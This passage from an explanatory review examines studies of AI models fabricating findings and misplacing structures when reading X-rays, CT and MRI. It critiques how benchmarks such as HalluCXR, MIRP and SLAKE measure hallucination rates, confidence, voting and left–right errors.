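Almost all of these errors were fabricated findings. Misidentifications occurred in only 4.6% of readings. The paper gives the same count, 1,875, for readings with a fabrication and for readings with either kind of error. That can't be quite right, because the misidentification count includes four refusals, which contain no findings. The true share of readings with a fabrication must be between 70% and 74%.

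It is unclear whether GPT-4o improved on GPT-4V. The new image set has the same make-up as the one Huppertz and colleagues used, without the angiograms, and may consist largely of the same images. On X-ray, CT and MRI, GPT-4V diagnosed 14 of 180 images correctly from the image alone and 44 with context, while GPT-4o diagnosed 24 and 59 correctly. But GPT-4o seems to have fabricated findings more often. GPT-4V made 142 fabrications in 206 image-only readings, so at most 69% of those readings contained one. GPT-4o's image-only rate was 84.4%, and few of those readings can have contained only misidentifications. Either the newer model fabricated more often, perhaps because it wrote more, or the radiologists counted more strictly the second time.

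LLaVA-Med, a model trained on biomedical images and text, had a hallucination rate nine percentage points lower than that of LLaVA-1.6, a general model from the same family. But its rate was no better than GPT-4o's, and it got fewer than half as many diagnoses right as GPT-4o did.

The radiologists also judged that the findings each system described, if real, would have supported its diagnosis in 93.9% of cases for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Gemini 2.0. A doctor who checks only whether the explanation fits the diagnosis will therefore catch few of the fabrications.

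### HalluCXR's six models and three questions

The Aachen radiologists chose images that clearly showed a disease, so their study reveals little about healthy patients. For HalluCXR, Wang and Li took 856 frontal chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, including 153 normal ones. They counted an image as normal if a labelling program found none of the abnormalities on its list in the hospital's report. Of the other images, 212 had one finding, 241 had two or three, and 250 had at least four.

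Six models answered three questions about each image, giving 15,408 answers in total. They had to describe "all findings visible", say whether one named finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the image. A keyword program compared each answer with the labels for twelve findings and counted the answer as hallucinated if it contained a fabrication or an omission.

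| Model | Describe all findings | Yes or no | Differential diagnosis | All three questions | Normal images, all three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 61.9% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 71.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
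| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 82.3% | 43.4% |

The paper's headline result is that 61.9% to 82.3% of answers contain hallucinations, depending on the model. The lowest rate is for BiomedCLIP, which compares the image with a fixed list of labels and reports those that match well enough, rather than writing text. Among the models that write answers, the lowest rate is 67.1%.

### What the headline rates include

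A normal image has no finding to omit, so the last column of the table counts only fabrications. The other columns count both fabrications and omissions. For GPT-5.1, the keyword program counted 4,039 fabrications and 1,303 omissions, so fabrications made up about three-quarters of the errors in its headline rate.

The mix of questions matters more. GPT-5.1's 71.1% is the average of its rates on the three questions, and its rate on the differential diagnosis question was more than three times its rate on the yes/no question. A differential diagnosis is supposed to list possibilities. If a model writes that a hazy area could be pneumonia or fluid, and the report mentions only fluid, the model has speculated as requested and has not claimed to see pneumonia. Wang and Li's program recognises negations such as "no evidence of", but they describe no similar rule for possibilities. On a normal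 image, the differential diagnosis question practically forces an error, because the model can be right only by rejecting the premise, and Wang and Li acknowledge that the question may invite speculation in such cases.

The yes/no results have a different flaw. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would be wrong on only 21%. LLaVA-NeXT did this and Gemini 3 Flash came close, so the two models with the lowest error rates in that column hardly distinguished present findings from absent ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on present findings and its accuracy on absent ones. LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.0%, which is chance, Gemini 3 Flash 52.7% and GPT-5.1 74.2%. Together with the error rates, these scores imply that Gemini 3 Flash answered "yes" to more than nine in ten questions about absent findings. GPT-5.1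 answered "yes" to about one in five of them, and missed about a third of the findings that were present.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often a model invents a finding when asked to describe a normal image. GPT-5.1 gave only about 30 clean differentials in the whole study, so at least 80% of its differentials on normal images must have counted as hallucinated. If its false-alarm rate on the yes/no question was also about one in five on normal images, its average of 54.0% over the three questions means that it fabricated a finding in roughly 43% to 63% of the normal images it described. For Gemini 3 Flash, the range is about 75% to 90%. These estimates are lower than the headline rates for the same question.

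Some of these fabrications may be real findings that the hospital's report omitted. The risk is high in this set because the 856 images come from only 220 patients, and the report on a repeat X-ray may say little more than that nothing has changed. Wang and Li did not penalise models for mentioning findings that the report called uncertain. Counting those findings as absent would have raised the rates by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, but that check doesn't cover omitted findings.

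A Gemini model served as the AI judge for five of the six models, including Gemini 3 Flash. This affects the ratings of type and severity but not the rates in the table, which come from the keyword program. There is little sign of bias towards Gemini 3 Flash, since the judge counted more fabrications for it (6,143) than for any other model it graded. A bigger problem is that the judge tends to flag too much. On normal images, it found a clinically dangerous error in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's answers, while the keyword program found an error of any kind in 7.6%.

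One of the paper's main conclusions, that normal images attract the most severe errors, is weaker when errors are counted per answer. The judge gave its highest severity rating to 51.9% of hallucinations on normal images, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. Per answer, however, only Gemini 3 Flash made severe errors most often on normal images, while the other five models made them most often on abnormal ones.

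### Why normal images are hard to describe

A model that reports twelve findings has twelve chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly reports each absent finding with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fabrication on a normal image is

$$1-(1-p)^{12}$$

The formula gives 22% when *p* is 2% and 52% when *p* is 6%, which is close to GPT-5.1's rate on normal images. Real errors are not independent, because a model that wrongly reports an enlarged heart is more likely to also report fluid in the lungs. The formula still explains how a model can be right about each finding more than nine times in ten but report a false finding in about half of all healthy patients.

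Some of the same guesses are correct on abnormal images. Nearly a third of the images in HalluCXR show a lung opacity (a patch that is whiter than normal lung), and nearly a third show fluid around the lung. A model that routinely reports both will often be right about sick patients, even though it is always wrong about healthy ones. Asking for findings makes the errors on healthy patients worse. HalluCXR told the models to be specific about "locations, severity, and notable features", which a healthy chest doesn't have.

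A comparison of two versions of one system supports this explanation. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues describe Harrison.ai's X-ray model in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. A second version, Harrison.Rad 1.5+, can also consult the company's other models and tends to write more detailed answers. On a simulated British radiology examination with only abnormal X-rays, the 1.5+ version had a median score of 86.5 out of 125, compared with 73.5 for the first version. On an older form of the examination, in which about half of the X-rays were normal, the 1.5+ version passed 15.7% of the papers and the first version passed 24.3%. Mall and colleagues attribute the lower pass rate to the detailed descriptions, which lost marks on normal cases.

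Models tend to invent familiar findings. Across the models in HalluCXR, the most frequently fabricated findings were lung opacity (29.6%), fluid around the lung (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). The most frequently missed were a widened central chest (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%), though the set contains only 18 images with a fracture and 21 with a pneumothorax. Wang and Li conclude that models over-report common findings and under-report rare ones. The rates fit that conclusion, but the rare findings here are also hard to see, which could also explain why models miss them. Testing models on findings that are rare but obvious would help separate the two explanations.

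### Stated confidence

Wang and Li asked for a confidence between 0% and 100% at the end of every prompt. Qwen2-VL stated 100% in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained a hallucination. The paper also reports calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of answers without hallucinations, where 0 is perfect. It was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1, 0.282 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash.

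Gemini's low figure is unlikely to describe all its answers. Fewer than 29% of them were clean, so a calibration error of 0.113 would require an average stated confidence of about 40% or less. Yet Wang and Li open their paper by describing models that fabricate findings on normal images with "near-perfect confidence". The figure may come mostly from yes/no answers, where Gemini was right 79% of the time because it nearly always answered "yes". Wang and Li could use only answers in which their program found a confidence number, and their 512-token limit may have cut off longer answers before the model gave one. GPT-5.1's differentials averaged 2,752 characters, about as much as 512 tokens can hold.

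Harrison.Rad 1.5 derives its confidence from internal signals, such as how widely the model spreads its attention, rather than from a number that the model writes. Mall and colleagues tested it on an AI-generated X-ray of an apple inside a human chest. The model reported a breast implant on the left, and its confidence remained high when they challenged it. In another example, it described a 3.5 cm tumour with a confidence of 0.81, and when asked whether it was sure about the size, it repeated the figure with a confidence of 0.82. Mall and colleagues take this steadiness as a sign of genuine certainty, though they say the signal is not yet calibrated. But an ordinary picture file has no scale, so the model may have had no way to measure the tumour, and confidence in a guess can be just as steady.

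### Length as a warning sign

In HalluCXR, answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean answers. Wang and Li suggest using length to flag possible hallucinations without a radiologist. A cut-off at 745 characters caught 68.7% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the clean ones. Length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.782 across all answers and 0.908 for InternVL2.

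Most of this reflects which question the model was answering. Answers to the yes/no question were short and often correct, while differentials were long and almost always counted as wrong. Within each question, length had an AUC of 0.789 for differentials but was much less useful for descriptions (0.645) and yes/no answers (0.449, slightly worse than guessing). Descriptions by the five models that write text averaged between 1,229 and 2,084 characters, so a cut-off at 745 would flag nearly all of them and wouldn't help a radiologist decide which to check.

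Part of the remaining link may arise because a longer answer names more findings and so has more chances to include a false one. Asking for shorter answers could reduce false findings, but the model might also leave out more real ones.

### Letting six models vote

Because the six models didn't all make the same mistakes, Wang and Li also combined them, accepting a finding only if enough models reported it.

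| Rule for accepting a finding | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Votes weighted by calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

The paper's claim that voting cuts fabrication by up to 84.8% compares the first rule, at 32.9%, with the last, at 5.0%. The first rule is not a realistic baseline, because it puts a finding in the report if any one of the six models reports it, and so includes the fabrications of all six.

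A fairer comparison is with one model on its own. The table doesn't list single models, but their average can be calculated by adding the shares for "at least one" through "at least six", which counts each model's report once, and dividing by six. The average model reports 9.0% of absent findings and misses about 56% of real ones. Compared with that, the best vote cuts fabrication by about 44% rather than 84.8%, and it misses slightly fewer real findings rather than more.

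The calibration-weighted vote balanced the two errors best, as measured by F1. It gave Gemini 3 Flash 39.5% of the total weight because that model had a low calibration error, but the low error may mean little if it comes mainly from yes/no answers. A vote also requires running several models on every image, although Wang and Li found that three of the six models did almost as well as all six. None of the rules is close to safe without a radiologist, since even the calibration-weighted vote misses more than a third of real findings.

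### Models built for radiology

Specialised models often have much lower published hallucination rates, but many of these rates measure something other than false findings. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five medical models on 478 patients who came to a Korean emergency department with fever or breathing problems. Three radiologists rated the reports without knowing who or what had written them. The study defined a hallucination as anything that a single frontal X-ray could not have supplied, such as a comparison with an earlier image, a phone call to a doctor or an unsupported measurement. It counted false findings separately, so when Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, reported a breathing tube in a woman who had none, the study recorded a false positive, not a hallucination.

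Every patient also had a CT scan on the same day, so the study could check the findings against CT, which is more reliable than a report. The false-opacity and false-fluid columns below show how often the reader reported each finding in patients whose CT did not show it.

| Reader | "Hallucination" | False lung opacity | Lung opacity missed | False fluid around the lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 14.9% | 39.3% | 2.5% |
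| AIRead | 0.3% | 29.4% | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 25.0% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 10.9% | 83.7% | 9.8% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 13.1% | 60.7% | 2.9% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 17.2% | 48.6% | 8.7% |

MAIRA-2, from Microsoft, had the most "hallucinations" but reported false opacities only slightly more often than the radiologists. MedGemma had the second-lowest hallucination rate of the five models, yet it reported a lung opacity in more than half of the patients who had none. A hospital that chose a model by its hallucination rate could get many more false findings.

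Some false opacities are misread shadows rather than fabrications. Overlapping ribs, vessels or skin folds can look like disease on an X-ray when CT shows none. The radiologists' own false-opacity rate of 14.9% gives a rough idea of how often this happens. CT also shows disease that an X-ray can't, so the figures for missed opacities count some that no reader could have seen.

MedGemma's writing style may have added to its false positives. Its reports had a median length of 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists' reports. The supplement to the journal version, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), gives MedGemma's prompt as "Describe this X-ray", and the model often responded with lists of possible explanations. A program trained on ordinary reports then labeled the findings in each text, and it may have counted some of these possibilities as findings. Lingshu had the lowest rate of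 false opacities, mainly because it rarely reported any opacities, and it missed more than four in five real ones.

AIRead, the only commercial product in the test, did best overall. The radiologists found its reports acceptable in 84.5% of ratings, compared with 74.3% for the original reports by their colleagues. It still reported false opacities about twice as often as those colleagues did, but missed far fewer real ones. Two of the senior authors hold shares in the company that makes AIRead, although an author without ties to the company controlled the data. The human reports may have been worse than usual because a strike by junior doctors greatly increased the workload during part of the study.

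The same difference in meaning affects the hallucination rates that Mall and colleagues quote from a comparison by the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong and others. MedRAX, a system that coordinates several specialised tools, had the highest rate at 53.8%, followed by MAIRA-2 at 19.3%, Gemini 2.5 at 10.8% and Harrison.Rad 1 at 5.7%. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Hong defines a hallucination as the mention of something that was not in the input, such as an earlier scan that never took place. She estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain such statements. Gemini 2.5's 10.8% doesn't contradict the much higher rates for Gemini models in Aachen and in HalluCXR, because those rates include false findings.

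False positives also occur in mammography. The model in *Cross-Modal Clinical Knowledge Integration for Mammography Report Generation* (2026) had false-positive rates of 29.6% and 31.5% for two categories of findings, and it did much worse on subtle findings than on prominent ones. The paper suggests that the model relies too much on patterns it has often seen, but doesn't test this directly.

### The newest models

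The July 2026 report on Harrison.Rad 1.5 also covers three general models from late 2025 and earlier in 2026. One part contains 1,053 questions on whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, where guessing would score 50%. Harrison.Rad 1.5 got 82.8% right, GPT-5.4 70.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 66.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 56.6%. These scores combine false alarms with missed disease, so they don't show how often either occurred.

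Mall and colleagues work for the company whose model scored highest, and their settings may have lowered the other models' scores. They ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens of output. A language model wrote the questions from the case records, and radiologists then reviewed them. Even so, the settings alone are unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between the specialised model and Claude, and none of the three general models passed any paper in either simulated examination.

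The report also includes individual readings with fabricated findings. On a pair of X-rays taken during treatment for pneumonia, Claude Opus 4.7 described catheters in the large veins on both sides of the chest, where there were none, and missed a large collection of fluid. Gemini 3 Flash falsely reported an enlarged heart in the same case. On an X-ray of a patient with heart failure, Gemini 3 Flash reported swollen lymph nodes that were not there and diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. GPT-5.4 read both cases correctly. The company picked these examples to promote its own product, so they prove that these models still fabricate findings but can't be used to estimate how often.

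Harrison.ai gives no fabrication rate for its own new model either. Its developers apply a method meant to suppress hallucinations when the model answers, but the report includes no test without it.

*Trick-or-Treat* (November 2026) scores invented and missed abnormalities separately, and removes the model's diagnoses before scoring so that speculation about a disease doesn't count as a false finding. HalluCXR's main rates would be much easier to interpret if Wang and Li had done the same. But *Trick-or-Treat* shows the model a clinical photograph beside an artificial X-ray, and scores the description of the photograph, not of the X-ray. A search in early December found no published rate of fabricated findings on real radiology images for general models released since the middle of 2026.

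## Wrong side, wrong organ, wrong place: how location errors are measured

Most of the error rates for later models come from tests that don't check where the model places a finding. In HalluCXR, the AI judge classed just 1,299 of 44,888 errors as spatial, but a judge can catch a misplaced finding only if it has the correct location to compare against.

Tests of location cover three abilities. The easiest is naming the body region. GPT-4V failed at this mainly on ultrasound, and recent models nearly always succeed on examination images. Saying where one structure lies relative to another, such as whether the liver is to the right of the stomach, has proved much harder. The third ability is marking a structure with a box or a point, which researchers call grounding.

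### Scoring a box

The usual score for a box is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that the model's box shares with the correct box by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{overlap}}{\text{predicted box}+\text{correct box}-\text{overlap}}$$

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't touch score 0. For three-dimensional scans, *RadSight* (2026) uses volumes instead of areas.

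Suppose a kidney fills the box from (300, 400) to (500, 600), and the model draws a box from (375, 475) to (575, 675). Each box is 200 × 200 pixels, an area of 40,000. They overlap in a square of 125 × 125 pixels, or 15,625, and together they cover 64,375. The IoU is 15,625 / 64,375, or 0.24. The model has found roughly the right place but missed about 60% of the kidney. A box centred on the kidney but twice as wide and twice as tall would contain the whole kidney and score almost the same, 0.25.

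Many studies count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. A box of the right size meets this threshold if it is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width.

### 418 requests to locate something

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, measured IoU on SLAKE, a public set of radiology images with boxes around organs and abnormalities. They turned the boxes into 418 requests, such as "Locate the liver." The prompt gave the image's size and asked for the corners of a box. For comparison, they scored a fixed box in the centre of every image.

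| Model | Mean IoU | IoU at least 0.5 | Mean IoU, smallest quarter of targets | Mean IoU, largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.13 | 4.3% | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.11 | 4.1% | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Fixed central box | 0.10 | 2.6% | | |
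| Grounding DINO | 0.08 | 0.7% | | |
| Lingshu | 0.07 | 2.6% | | |
| MedGemma | 0.05 | 0.0% | | |

The two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, did worse than the central box, as did Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in everyday photographs. The boxes drawn by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were acceptable about seven times as often as the central box, though more than four in five still failed. Chen and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf model meaningfully beats the central box, which understates these two models' results.

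Small targets were much harder for most models. This is partly because of the formula, since a box that is off by 50 pixels scores almost as well on a lung but can miss a nodule completely. Models also tended to draw a box around a whole organ when asked for a small lesion in it. On one CT slice with a small lung cancer, only one of five models, Gemini 3 Flash, drew a box that overlapped the tumour.

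The answer format may have lowered some scores, because every model had to give the corners of its box in the same order and on the same scale. A model trained on a different order or scale could put the box in the wrong place even if it had recognised the organ. Unreadable answers were not the problem for the leading models, which returned a readable box for 99% to 100% of the requests.

### Boxes on the wrong side

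Chen and colleagues also counted side-swaps for 56 requests that named a side, such as "Left Kidney". A side-swap is a box whose centre falls in the opposite half of the image from the correct box's centre.

| Model | Side-swaps | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 56 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 56 | 5.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 of 56 | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 of 56 | 32.1% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 41 of 56 | 73.2% |
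| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 56 | 75.0% |

A model that picked sides at random would swap about half of them, and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of swapping 42 or more. GPT-5.1 therefore distinguishes left from right but mostly gets them backwards, most likely because it often ignores the mirror convention. It would swap 75% if it took "left" to mean the left of the picture on half of the requests and guessed on the rest, or if it took "left" that way on three-quarters of them and applied the convention correctly on the others.

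Chen and colleagues describe the measure as independent of the display convention because both boxes use the same image coordinates. This is true of the scoring, but the model still has to interpret "left kidney", and their description of the prompt doesn't mention a convention. An obvious remedy is to state it, as in *RadContour* (2026), a test of outlining structures on 3D scans. Its prompt explains how each view is displayed and adds "Do not confuse left and right". Running GPT-5.1 with and without such an instruction would show how many of its swaps come from misunderstanding the convention.

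GPT-5.5 swapped no sides in 56 requests, but with so few requests its true rate could still be around 5%. The result also doesn't prove that the model located the organs from the image, because a model can choose the correct half of nearly every standard image by applying the mirror convention alone. Newer models are not always better, since Gemini 3 Flash swapped sides six times as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

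Other recent models also confuse left and right. In one case from *BrainTRACE* (2026), a brain MRI benchmark, GPT-5.4 reversed the two in a one-sentence description. In an example from Mall and colleagues, a mass was in the left upper lung, but Claude Opus 4.7 reported it on the right. GPT-5.4 named the correct side but mistook the mass for a calcified growth in the central chest or chest wall.

The models do receive information about sides. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on everyday images by reversing the code that gives each patch its horizontal position in the image encoder, without changing the pixels. On 84% to 93% of left–right questions, the model then gave the same answer as for a flipped image. Other changes to the code, such as shifting it by half the width of the image, also reversed many answers,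 so part of the effect comes from disrupting the code in general. But the result suggests that the models use position information in their answers, and that medical side errors may arise when a model translates the picture's left into the patient's left. The experiment doesn't test that translation, because everyday images have no mirror convention.

### Pointing to the wrong organ

A low IoU can mean that a box is in the wrong organ or merely that it is too large. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist check for the first kind of error on chest X-rays. They laid an 8 × 8 grid over each image, told the model which finding was present, and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. An answer counted as a hit if the finding covered at least half of the chosen cell. The radiologist then reviewed the misses on frontal images and marked those in anatomically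 implausible places, such as fluid in the lungs placed over the heart.

| Reader | Hits | Implausible place |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% | |
| Conventional image classifier | 59.9% | |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 18.0% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Random cell | 11.9% | |

GPT-5 placed findings in an implausible part of the body about a third as often as GPT-4o. Both models made some crude errors, such as locating a collapsed lung in the shoulder on the same image. The 6.3% rate probably leaves out most wrong-side errors, because the opposite lung is still a plausible place for fluid or a collapse.

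Choosing cells at random is also too weak a baseline. GPT-4o nearly always chose a central cell for an enlarged heart and was right 89.1% of the time, while GPT-5 varied its answers more and scored 72.0%. At its most predictable setting, MedGemma chose one of the same two central cells in 96.7% of its answers. A model that always chose the centre would score well on heart findings and badly on lung findings, so an average over nine findings can hide how little the model uses the image.

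Without worked examples, MedGemma's medical training didn't help it point to the right location. Gemma 3, the general model it is based on, had a hit rate of 17.6%. With three worked examples, MedGemma's hit rate rose to 32.0% and Gemma 3's to 25.5%. The images given to the models were only 256 × 256 pixels, which may have hidden small findings.

### Left, right, above and below on CT

*Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with yes/no questions that didn't require coordinates, such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?". Its benchmark, MIRP, contains 4,878 abdominal CT slices. A segmentation program outlined the structures on each slice, and the researchers calculated the correct answer from the centres of the two structures in the question. They randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that a model couldn't succeed by knowing where organs usually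 are. In the prompt, they also told the models to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy.

GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro all scored about 50%, no better than chance. Wolf and colleagues then rescored the left–right answers against textbook anatomy. In another test, they placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on the two structures and referred to these markers in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?".

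| Model | Left–right, scored by the image | Left–right, scored by the textbook | All questions, organ names and best markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% | 55.2% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% | 53.9% |

A model could score 50% on the turned images either by guessing or by always answering from textbook anatomy. GPT-4o's 75.7% is what one would expect if it answered from textbook anatomy on about half of the questions and guessed on the rest.

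The best evidence for recitation comes from removing the organ names from the questions. When the question became "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.7% to over 85%, and Pixtral exceeded 75% with coloured dots. Both tests used the same markers, so the models never had to find the organs, and the names alone were enough to lower accuracy. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 improved less and also did poorly with markers on a blank white image, so they have trouble even with simple positions.

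The left–right questions are ambiguous. To a radiologist, "right of the stomach" means towards the patient's right, which is the picture's left on a standard slice, so MIRP would mark the clinically correct answer as wrong. When a peer reviewer asked whether the unusual orientations had caused the errors, Wolf and colleagues replied that results were also poor on slices in the standard view. The ambiguity could still explain some of this, because a model that followed the clinical convention would fail every left–right question on those slices. GPT-4o and Pixtral did well in the two orientations where the patient's left is also the picture's left. The ambiguity can't explain errors on the above–below questions, though, and the models can't have done much better on those, because their overall scores were also about 50%.

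Another reviewer rejected the paper partly because it didn't test whether the models could recognise the organs. Wolf and colleagues answered that they had run such a test and its results were consistent with the rest, but they had left it out. The marker tests don't depend on organ recognition, because a model can compare two letters without recognising a kidney.

Researchers can test models without artificially turning images by using images of patients with unusual anatomy. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of rare variants and 100 matched images of ordinary anatomy. Average accuracy was 71% on the ordinary images and 28% on the rare ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 43.9%, while that of three medical students fell from 91.2% to 83.0%. In people whose organs are mirrored from birth, most models still placed the tip of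 the heart on the patient's left. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases.

Many of these questions require counting, so the 28% figure doesn't measure location accuracy. But the same gap appeared when Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3-VL model had to draw a box around each structure they counted. GPT-5.5 made no left-right errors, which would be stronger evidence if the result also held for patients with mirrored organs.

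### Leaving the measurement to another program

Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026), from the group behind MIRP, later replaced the model's spatial judgment with a simple calculation in *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification*. In their system, a language component extracts two organs and a relation from the question. A separate detector, trained on CT slices, finds the organs, and a fixed rule compares the positions of their centres.

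On 938 MIRP questions, Qwen2-VL scored 51.6% on its own and 94.1% as part of this system. MedGemma rose from 51.8% to 91.6%. Of the 55 errors that remained in the Qwen2-VL version, 40 came from organs that the detector missed or placed inaccurately, and 15 came from misread questions. The fixed rule matches the way MIRP defines its correct answers, so the score mainly measures the detector's accuracy. It also shows that the slices contain enough information to answer nearly every question.

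*nnInteractive Agent* (2026) divides the work similarly on 3D scans, with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code operating a segmentation tool. The agents' outlines scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on nine named bones of a left foot, where 1 is perfect, and between 0.46 and 0.87 on three calf muscles in an MRI scan. Much of the accuracy on the foot came from the tool, which needed only a single point to score at least 0.92 on every bone.

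### Whole CT scans

A radiologist also has to judge depth and height across hundreds of slices. *Lost in Volume* (Monon, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight medical models on 1,601 whole CT scans. Its benchmark, CT-SpatialVQA, has 9,077 questions about side, height, depth, distance from the centre of the body, neighbouring structures and the extent of a finding. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed unsuitable ones. Human reviewers checked 12% of the remaining questions and agreed with 95% of those.

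Three language models judged each answer, and by their combined verdict the eight tested models averaged 34.1% correct. CT-Chat did best at 43.7%, followed by MedEvalKit at 40.2% and MedGemma 1.5 at 38.2%. The models did worse on height and depth than on whether something was central or peripheral. CT-Chat comes from the same research project as the scans, so part of its lead may come from earlier exposure to this collection.

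Monon and colleagues describe the results as "often below random", but the models answered in their own words, and free-text questions have no fixed score for guessing like the 50% of a yes/no test such as MIRP. A wrong answer may also have little to do with location. A model that can't detect a nodule will fail a question about which lobe contains it, even if it can tell the lobes apart. The paper attributes the failures partly to reliance on prior knowledge, but it includes no test with the scan removed or swapped, which would be needed to show that.

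Scoring answers by their word overlap with the reference answers would have been misleading here, since a wrong location can differ from the right one by a single word, as with "left lower lobe" and "right lower lobe." The model with the most overlap got only 31.5% right, while CT-Chat, the most accurate, had the least overlap on one standard measure.

### Showing the model the right place

If models fail because they look in the wrong place, showing them the right place should improve their answers. Chen and colleagues tested this on 589 SLAKE questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes. They cropped each image to the box around the correct region and compared the models' answers for the cropped and full images. The figures below are for questions with short answers, such as yes or no.

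| Model | Full image | Cropped to the correct box | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% | −11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% | −0.9 |

Scores on questions with longer answers also fell, by 3.7 to 8.6 points. Chen and colleagues think the crop removed context that the models needed. This is plausible, and almost certain for questions about an organ's position or its size relative to the body, which nobody can judge from a picture of that organ alone. The models may also have scored lower because a tight crop is small or looks unlike their training images. Testing a crop of the same size from a random place would help separate these explanations, as the paper acknowledges.

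The smallest of these drops, 0.9 points, could be noise, but a drop of 18 points is too large to dismiss. Over all SLAKE questions with longer answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 35.4% to 36.6% in the cropping test, although it fell on the questions with cropped images. Its score must therefore have risen on the other questions, where the model saw the same full image both times.

The experiment rules out cropping as a simple fix. Better localisation might still help, because a system could outline the right region and leave the rest of the image visible.

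### Training on answers and training on boxes

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 medical questions and answers to test how training affected the boxes it draws. One version was trained only on these questions and answers. A second also received location requests with shuffled boxes, which taught it the format but not the correct positions. A third received the questions and answers plus 1,391 location requests with correct boxes, which made up about 15% of its training material.

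| Training | Mean IoU | IoU at least 0.5 | Short answers correct on SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 4.1% | 64.6% |
| Answers only | no usable box | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.02 | 0.2% | 79.7% |
| Answers and correct boxes | 0.39 | 40.2% | 78.4% |

Training on answers alone made the model better at answering but left it unable to draw a box. It returned no boxes for the 418 requests, instead writing phrases such as "Left Lung". Repeating the training with a different random seed gave the same result. A developer who checked only the answers would miss this loss. When the training also included the correct boxes, the model kept its gain in accuracy and located structures better than GPT-5.5.

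Nearly half of the test images had also appeared in training, but the IoU on the others was still 0.36. The model may have achieved some of that by learning where each organ usually appears, which is another form of textbook knowledge. The liver, for example, lies in much the same place on many abdominal slices. Comparing the model with a program that always draws the average box for the named organ would show how much the model depends on the individual image. Usual positions make it harder to explain the model's gain on the smallest quarter of targets, from 0.01 to 0.24, when those targets are lesions, which have no usual place.

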